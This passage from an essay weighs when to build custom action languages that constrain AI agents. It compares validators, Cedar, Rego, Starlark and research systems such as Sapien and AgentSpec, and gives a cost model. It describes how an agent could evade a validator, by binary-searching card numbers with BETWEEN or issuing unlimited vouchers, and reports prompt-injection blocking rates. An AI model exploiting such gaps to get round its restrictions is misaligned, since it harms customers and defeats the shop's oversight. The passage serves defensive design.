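| Interpreter | 10 and 20 both count as inside the range, and "BETWEEN 20 AND 10" matches nothing |
| Validator | Every rule about comparisons also applies to BETWEEN |
| Tests | The generator writes programs with BETWEEN, including nested and negated ones |
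| Guide | The agent learns that the keyword exists and what it means for dates with a time of day |

The validator deserves the most attention. Suppose it forbids the agent to use the column with customers' card numbers, and enforces this by checking every comparison. If BETWEEN is added to the language and nobody extends the check to it, the agent can get around the restriction, even if the new code is correct and the old code is unchanged. It can ask whether a customer's card number lies in the lower half of the possible range, then in the lower half of what remains, and so on. A 16-digit number has 10^16 possibilities, so 54 questions are enough to find it.

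An auditor who reads 200 to 400 lines an hour can read 100 new lines in 15 to 30 minutes. But reading only the changes wouldn't reveal the hole in this example, because it is in the validator's old code, which was correct until BETWEEN was added.

The refund desk could run into the same problem with vouchers. The manager asks for a statement such as "voucher 50.00", and a model updates the grammar, parser and interpreter. The validator still adds up a program's refunds by the rules from the first version, and the last of those rules says:

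```
total(any other statement) = 0
```

A voucher is an "other statement", so the validator counts it as zero, and the agent can give away a voucher for 5,000 euros. The old tests all pass, and the property test with the pretend bank doesn't catch the problem because its generator doesn't write vouchers and its bank counts only payments. Even a proof that no program pays out more than 200 euros stays valid if "paying out" means sending money through the bank.

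A more careful first version would have avoided this by listing every statement:

```
total(find order N)  = 0
total(message T)     = 0
total(escalate)      = 0
```

If the validator rejects any statement it has no specific rule for, the first program that uses vouchers fails validation, and somebody has to ask the manager whether vouchers count towards the limit. In some programming languages, the compiler can also reject a validator that doesn't cover every kind of statement. This takes two extra lines of code, but the designers have to think of it before the language grows.

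Each new statement can also interact with all the existing ones. With 5 statements there are 10 pairs, with 10 there are 45, and with 20 there are 190. Most pairs are harmless, but an auditor has to check them to find the ones that aren't. This may partly explain why bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier tended to appear when its developers changed the instructions.

*MSLL* (2026), which presents a tool for trying out grammars, reports that a DSL's grammar, examples and tools often change together and that people find these changes hard to manage by hand. Constrained decoding adds another component to keep up to date. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes software that can add a grammar rule while the model is still writing, and tests it with up to 32 changes in a single request. An action language whose grammar changed that often would be very hard to audit, because nobody could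 approve each version before the agent used it.

Machines can easily rerun the old tests and check an old proof against the new code, but someone has to decide what the tests and the proof should now cover.

### What happens to the old programs?

Some changes to a grammar make existing programs invalid. If the shop decides that every refund must include a currency, "refund 35.00" no longer works. Most of the agent's programs run once and don't need repair, but the shop has to update the examples in the guide, the tests, and any programs it has saved for regular use.

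Zhang, Hebig and Strüber, in *Leveraging LLMs to support co-evolution between definitions and instances of textual DSLs*, tried to have models do this. They took seven small languages from GitHub, each with an old grammar, a new grammar and a program written for the old one. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had to adapt the program without losing comments or formatting. Each model had ten attempts per language. The table shows the average number of lines it lost or changed wrongly:

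| Language | Lines in the program | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| smart-dsl | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| xtext-dnn | 33 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| mongoBeans | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| plantuml | 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| xtext-orm | 72 | 0 | 12.3 |
| isis-script | 98 | 23.1 | 29.5 |
| CheckerDSL | 173 | 57.9 | 11.6 |

Both models did well with short programs and badly with the two longest. On CheckerDSL, Claude usually dropped about the last 30 lines, and in two attempts it only gave advice on how to make the changes. GPT-4o returned the old program unchanged in seven of ten attempts, which looks better than Claude's result because few lines needed changing.

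These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models routinely handle far more than 173 lines and no longer typically cut off the end of a short file. Zhang and colleagues also suggest having a model write a migration program, which people could test once and then apply to every file.

Adapting code to a new version of a software library is a related task that has also proved difficult. Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin's *What a diff makes* (2025) found that models did better when given a list of the differences between the two versions. When their tool adapted a simulation of typhoid, it identified 65 percent of the necessary changes in one run and 80 percent over several runs. It wrote 47 percent of the changes perfectly.

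In an action language, the parser would catch many of the missing changes. It wouldn't catch a saved program that still has valid syntax but now does something else. For example, if the shop changed "refund" to include postage, every saved program that uses it would pay out more, with no error message.

A language can also become so widely used that it is hard to change. The developer who threw away the first AI-written version of his SQLite tools also maintains PerfettoSQL, a dialect of SQL for analysing how software performs. In *syntaqlite*, he writes that Google has more than 200,000 lines of it. The existing tools he tried rejected valid code, misread statements or silently changed their meaning while reformatting them. A team that invents a dialect may therefore have to build its own tools and update them whenever the language changes. Models now make building them easier.

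### Forty languages in one company

The prompt is probably the smallest of these costs. If the refund desk's guide is 3,000 tokens long and the agent reads it for each of its 2,000 programs a month, it reads 6 million tokens a month. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per million, that costs the shop 18 dollars.

An agent that works for every department of a large company might need forty language guides, or 120,000 tokens, before it reads a complaint. Anthropic's solution for tool descriptions is to load only the ones a task requires, and that would work here too. But the agent then has to recognise which language it needs, and somebody has to keep forty descriptions accurate enough for it to choose.

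Agents can also confuse the languages with each other. "Refund" might include postage in the refund desk's language but not in the accounts department's. An agent with both guides in its prompt can easily write a valid program with the wrong meaning, as when DeepSeek used a term from the wrong GPU language. Auditors and people who move between departments can make the same mistake.

Staff time grows with the number of languages, even if each one stays small. If each of the forty languages changes by 100 lines a month, reading only the new lines takes 10 to 20 hours a month, not counting the time needed to check how they affect the old rules. The department's manager also has to answer questions about each change, because the people who maintain the code can't know, for example, whether a voucher counts as a refund.

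Repairs also multiply with the number of languages. If twelve of the forty languages can send money and each has its own primitive for it, a change at the bank requires twelve repairs and twelve reviews. The languages could instead share one payment primitive, one parser, and one set of rules for loops and numbers, which would make them nearly a single language with forty vocabularies. The company would then need only one repair, though a fault in the shared code would affect every department that uses it.

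## When is a new language worth building?

Sharing one parser among forty languages reduces the work, but a company may save even more work by not writing a parser at all. It can use a small, restricted language that already exists, or enforce many rules with ordinary tools instead. A new language is worth building only if it offers something that these alternatives don't.

### How much of the code is new?

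The options differ mainly in how much trusted code a team has to write and audit itself. The shop would also rely on other people's code, but many users have already tested it, so the shop's auditors can concentrate on the new code.

| Option | New trusted code at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Fixed tools with typed arguments | Schemas, and a counter for the running total |
| A library inside an existing language | The library, and restrictions that stop programs from bypassing it |
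| A cut-down existing language | A parser or filter for the permitted part, and often an interpreter |
| An established restricted language | The shop's rules, and the code that supplies them with data |
| An audited core that several domains share | The desk's own statements and rules, once the core exists |
| A new language | Grammar, parser, validator and interpreter |

Every option also needs the refund primitive, so somebody always has to check which account the money goes into.

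In *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, Joshi describes a good library as a lighter version of a DSL. His framework for distributed systems has four main parts, for computation, networking, storage and time, and a model can use them without learning new syntax. He built his testing language inside Java, so Java's compiler checks its grammar with no extra work. That works well for tests, but a shop that did the same for a refund agent would have to block the agent from using the rest of Java.

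A cut-down language isn't necessarily small, as Confit SQL's 5,000-line parser shows.

The established restricted languages include Cedar and Rego, which are both for policies, CEL, which is for short conditions, and Starlark, a small dialect of Python. Rego could enforce the refund limit with very little new code. Suppose the agent fills in a list of refunds instead of writing a program, and the shop's software gives Rego the whole list before paying anything:

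```
allow if {
    sum([r.amount | some r in input.refunds]) <= 200
}
```

The rule adds up the amounts and allows the list only if the total is at most 200 euros. The shop doesn't need to write a parser, because the list can be in a standard data format. The agent has to write out five refunds instead of a loop, which hardly matters for five parcels.

Even these three lines need an audit. If the list contains refunds of 250 and -50 euros, the total is 200 and the rule allows them. The shop's software might then pay the 250 euros and report an error for the negative amount. Somebody has to think of adding a rule that every amount must be positive.

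A list isn't enough if the agent needs conditions, for example to refund only parcels that arrived more than three days late. Starlark has conditions and loops over fixed lists, and its programs can affect the outside world only through functions the surrounding software provides. The shop could provide a refund function that records each payment without making it. When the program finishes, ordinary code would add up the payments, check the total, and make either all of them or none. The new trusted code would be a few functions and the check of the total, and the agent could write something very close to Python.

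### What Amazon reuses

Amazon uses an established language, Cedar, to restrict agents. In AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the customer's Cedar policies and blocks any call that no policy permits. This policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

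AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that natural language is too ambiguous for security rules and Python is too hard to analyse, partly because a Python program may have unintended side effects or never finish. Cedar has no loops and can't store anything between requests, so software can work out what a set of policies allows.

This is a shared core with a thin layer for each domain. A customer describes the tools and writes policies for them, and AWS's software turns the descriptions into a schema. If a policy refers to a tool or an argument that doesn't exist, Cedar rejects the policy before anyone uses it. A separate analysis translates the policies into mathematical formulas to look for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, someone wrote "and" instead of "or", so the policy allows refunds only to customers who are both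 Gold and Platinum members, which nobody can be.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, someone adds a condition to an exception in a rule about bulk discounts. The analysis shows that the new version allows more than the old one, such as a discount on 73 units of a limited-edition product, even though the change looks stricter. Such comparisons make later audits easier, and a team with its own language would have to build a tool for them itself.

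Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, says in *Agent Safety is a Box* that most people don't want to learn Cedar. Customers can also describe a policy in English and let a model translate it into Cedar. The same checks then test the translation for errors. AWS says the checks make the generated policies significantly more accurate, but doesn't give figures.

These checks can't detect a wrong number in a policy. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds should be allowed for 500 dollars or less, but the policy requires the amount to be less than 500, so a customer owed exactly 500 dollars gets nothing. The policy is consistent, so an analysis that looks for contradictions won't find the mistake. Cedar's proofs and millions of tests won't find it either, because it is in the thin layer.

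Cedar also can't enforce the refund desk's limit by itself, because it evaluates each request separately, as a schema does. Brooker suggests a rule that each order may be refunded only once, but that also requires a record of earlier refunds. An application that uses Cedar directly can include the total so far in every request, and a policy can then compare the new total with 200 euros. But the shop has to write and audit the code that keeps the total, because it becomes trusted code.

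### Three teams that designed their own

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs agents on cloud servers without trusting the servers' operator. Omega has its own small policy language, but a compiler translates each policy into Rego, which an existing program evaluates. The new code that must be trusted is therefore mainly the compiler and the software that intercepts the agent's calls.

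An Omega policy can restrict which functions an agent calls, with what arguments and how often. At the refund desk, a policy could allow at most five refunds of at most 40 euros each. That would keep the total within 200 euros, but it would also block a single refund of 150 euros.

In a test with five kinds of attack, about 98 percent of attacks succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. The researchers wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. For one kind of attack, the policy depends on the user to refuse a request for confirmation. Bodea and colleagues describe the checks as implemented in Rego, so the test may not have involved the compiler.

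Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed one grammar for household robots, self-driving cars and agents that write code. A rule names an event, a condition and a response:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the robot pours something, the software checks whether the target is allowed to get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. This one rule prevented 96 risky actions in the tests.

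The parser is the same in every domain, but someone has to write each condition as a Python function for the domain. In this example, the function has a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. If somebody adds laptops to the list, the rule's text stays the same, so an auditor has to read the function too.

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an older OpenAI model, draft rules and conditions. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another set a speed limit for cars in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. The shared parser couldn't prevent these mistakes because the rules were syntactically valid.

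Unlike Amazon's gateway, AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers, so a forgotten rule leaves a hole.

Sapien makes the best case for a new language. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, argue that an agent's permissions often have to depend on what it has already done and seen. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. Nobody can write the recipient into a policy in advance, because the agent has to look up the transactions first. In Sapien's language, a policy for this task could look like this:

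```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_me_money),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_received))
```

The dot means "and then", and "@history" stores the result of the first call. Two short Python functions check the recipient and the amount against that result. The agent can't send money before it has looked up the transactions, and it can't pay someone who doesn't appear in them. But if Anna sent 20 euros and Ben sent 500, this policy would let the agent pay Anna 500, because each function checks only one argument.

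Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and examined whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal:

| | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked on AgentDojo (short tasks, four models) | 83 to 87% | 93 to 95% |
| Attacks blocked on Toolathlon (long tasks, one model) | 32% | 65% |

Sapien blocked twice as many attacks on the long tasks as the list of permitted tools did. Some of that advantage may come from limiting arguments, which the list didn't do, rather than from remembering earlier calls. Cedar and Rego can also limit arguments, but the experiment didn't include them.

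In Sapien, a model writes a new policy for each task, so no person has to. On Toolathlon, writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds, and a task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without any policy. Nobody audits these policies. The design depends on the model translating the user's request faithfully, which effectively makes the model part of the trusted code. In one case the model used the wrong name for an argument, so the policy left the real argument unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues note that checking policies against the tools' schemas would catch this error; Cedar already does this check.

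### After how many programs does a language pay?

A simple model can show how much cheaper code changes the decision. Let D be the time for designing the language, G the time for writing its code and A the time for auditing it. If the language saves a reviewer the time s on every program, it pays for itself after N programs:

```
N = (D + G + A) / s
```

No published project has measured all four quantities, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose design takes 5 days, coding 10 days and the audit 5 days, and the language saves 20 minutes per program. With eight-hour days, a day has 480 minutes:

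```
by hand:    (5 + 10 + 5) × 480 / 20 = 480 programs
with AI:    (5 +  1 + 5) × 480 / 20 = 264 programs
free code:  (5 +  0 + 5) × 480 / 20 = 240 programs
```

Cutting the coding time from ten days to one reduces N by 45 percent. Even if coding took no time, half of the original work would remain, so further progress in code generation would barely change N.

The benefit depends heavily on the audit. A language that only filters the rows of an internal report might need half a day of checking, because a mistake shows someone the wrong rows. A language that moves money might need 30 days. With the other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

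| | Audit | N with 10 days of coding | N with 1 day of coding | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report filter | 0.5 days | 372 | 156 | 58% |
| First example | 5 days | 480 | 264 | 45% |
| Payment language | 30 days | 1,080 | 864 | 20% |

AI saves nine days in every row, as long as it takes to review 216 programs. That is most of the total time for the report filter and a fifth of it for the payment language. The saving disappears if the model's code takes nine days longer to audit than a programmer's would, which is conceivable for the payment language but not for the filter.

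Twenty minutes is a lot for one program. The refund agent's programs take only one or two minutes to read, so the refund desk would need 2,640 to 5,280 of them to recover 11 days of work. That would take roughly six to eleven weeks at the desk's volume. A department that wrote 50 such programs a month would need more than four years.

Each later change to the language takes more time to design, code and audit. Suppose a department writes 30 programs a month, each saving 20 minutes. It saves 600 minutes a month and recovers the 11 days in about nine months. If the language changes every month and each change takes half a day, the department saves only 360 minutes a month and needs about 15 months to recover the 11 days. If it wrote only 12 programs a month, the changes would take up all the time saved, and it would never recover the 11 days.

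The formula compares a new language with reading every program by hand, but the shop has other choices. Suppose an established language takes 4 days to set up and saves 18 minutes per program, while a new one takes 11 days and saves 20. The new language then costs seven extra days and saves two extra minutes per program:

```
N = (11 - 4) × 480 / (20 - 18) = 1,680 programs
```

The new language is now worth building only if it will be used for more than six times as many programs. If both options save the same amount of reading, it is never worth building. This may be true for the refund desk, because the Rego rule enforces the same limit on the same refunds.

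If nobody would have read the programs, the benefit of the language is the losses it prevents. If 20 of the 2,000 programs a month would overpay by an average of 100 euros, the shop saves 2,000 euros a month. At an assumed 80 euros an hour, the 11 days cost 7,040 euros, which the shop recovers in three and a half months. But the cheaper options that add up the refunds would prevent the same losses.

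### Which domains deserve their own language?

The same conditions that make a language safe to rely on also make it easier to pay for:

| | Favours a new language | Favours reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Thousands of similar programs | A dozen programs, or a different task each time |
| Changes | The same few actions for years | New actions every month |
| Primitives | A few narrow ones | Many, or some that can run arbitrary code |
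| Rules | Software can check nearly all of them | A person still has to read most programs |
| Existing languages | None can express an important rule | One can, with a few lines of extra code |

Narrow primitives help with every option, because a checker has to determine what a request will do from the request itself. Tiffany and colleagues contrast a tool that sends a stated amount to a stated person with a tool that runs any Python program it receives. A policy can restrict the first through its arguments, but the text of a Python program doesn't readily show what the program will do. If the shop's only refund function can also edit customer records, the shop should write a narrower function before it considers designing a grammar.

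Some domains have important rules that no code can check. On both benchmarks, more than 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on meaning, such as what a message or document contained. Sapien can ask a model whether an email is a faithful summary of a document, but an attacker may be able to fool that model. If a refund agent wrote its own letters to customers, somebody might still want to read each one, and the language would then save little time even if it controlled the payments well.

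A rule is also more worth auditing when it covers many situations. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for 750 risky situations in code, 12 for 250 in the household and 6 for 8 on the road. The ratio for code reflects the benchmark's design more than the language, since the benchmark has 25 categories with 30 cases each. In domains with little repetition, such as driving, an auditor has to read nearly one rule for every situation.

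A team can measure all this instead of estimating it in advance. The shop could start with a list of refunds and a Rego rule, and record the requests that don't fit, the rules it can't express and the minutes people spend reviewing. After three months it would know how many programs it writes and how much review time it could still save.

If the only complaint is that the agent has to write out five refunds instead of a loop, the shop should leave things as they are. If the agent often needs conditions, Starlark is the next option to try. A new language makes sense if several departments need the same kind of rule and neither Rego nor Starlark can express it clearly enough for their managers to check. The departments could then share the cost of one parser and one audit.
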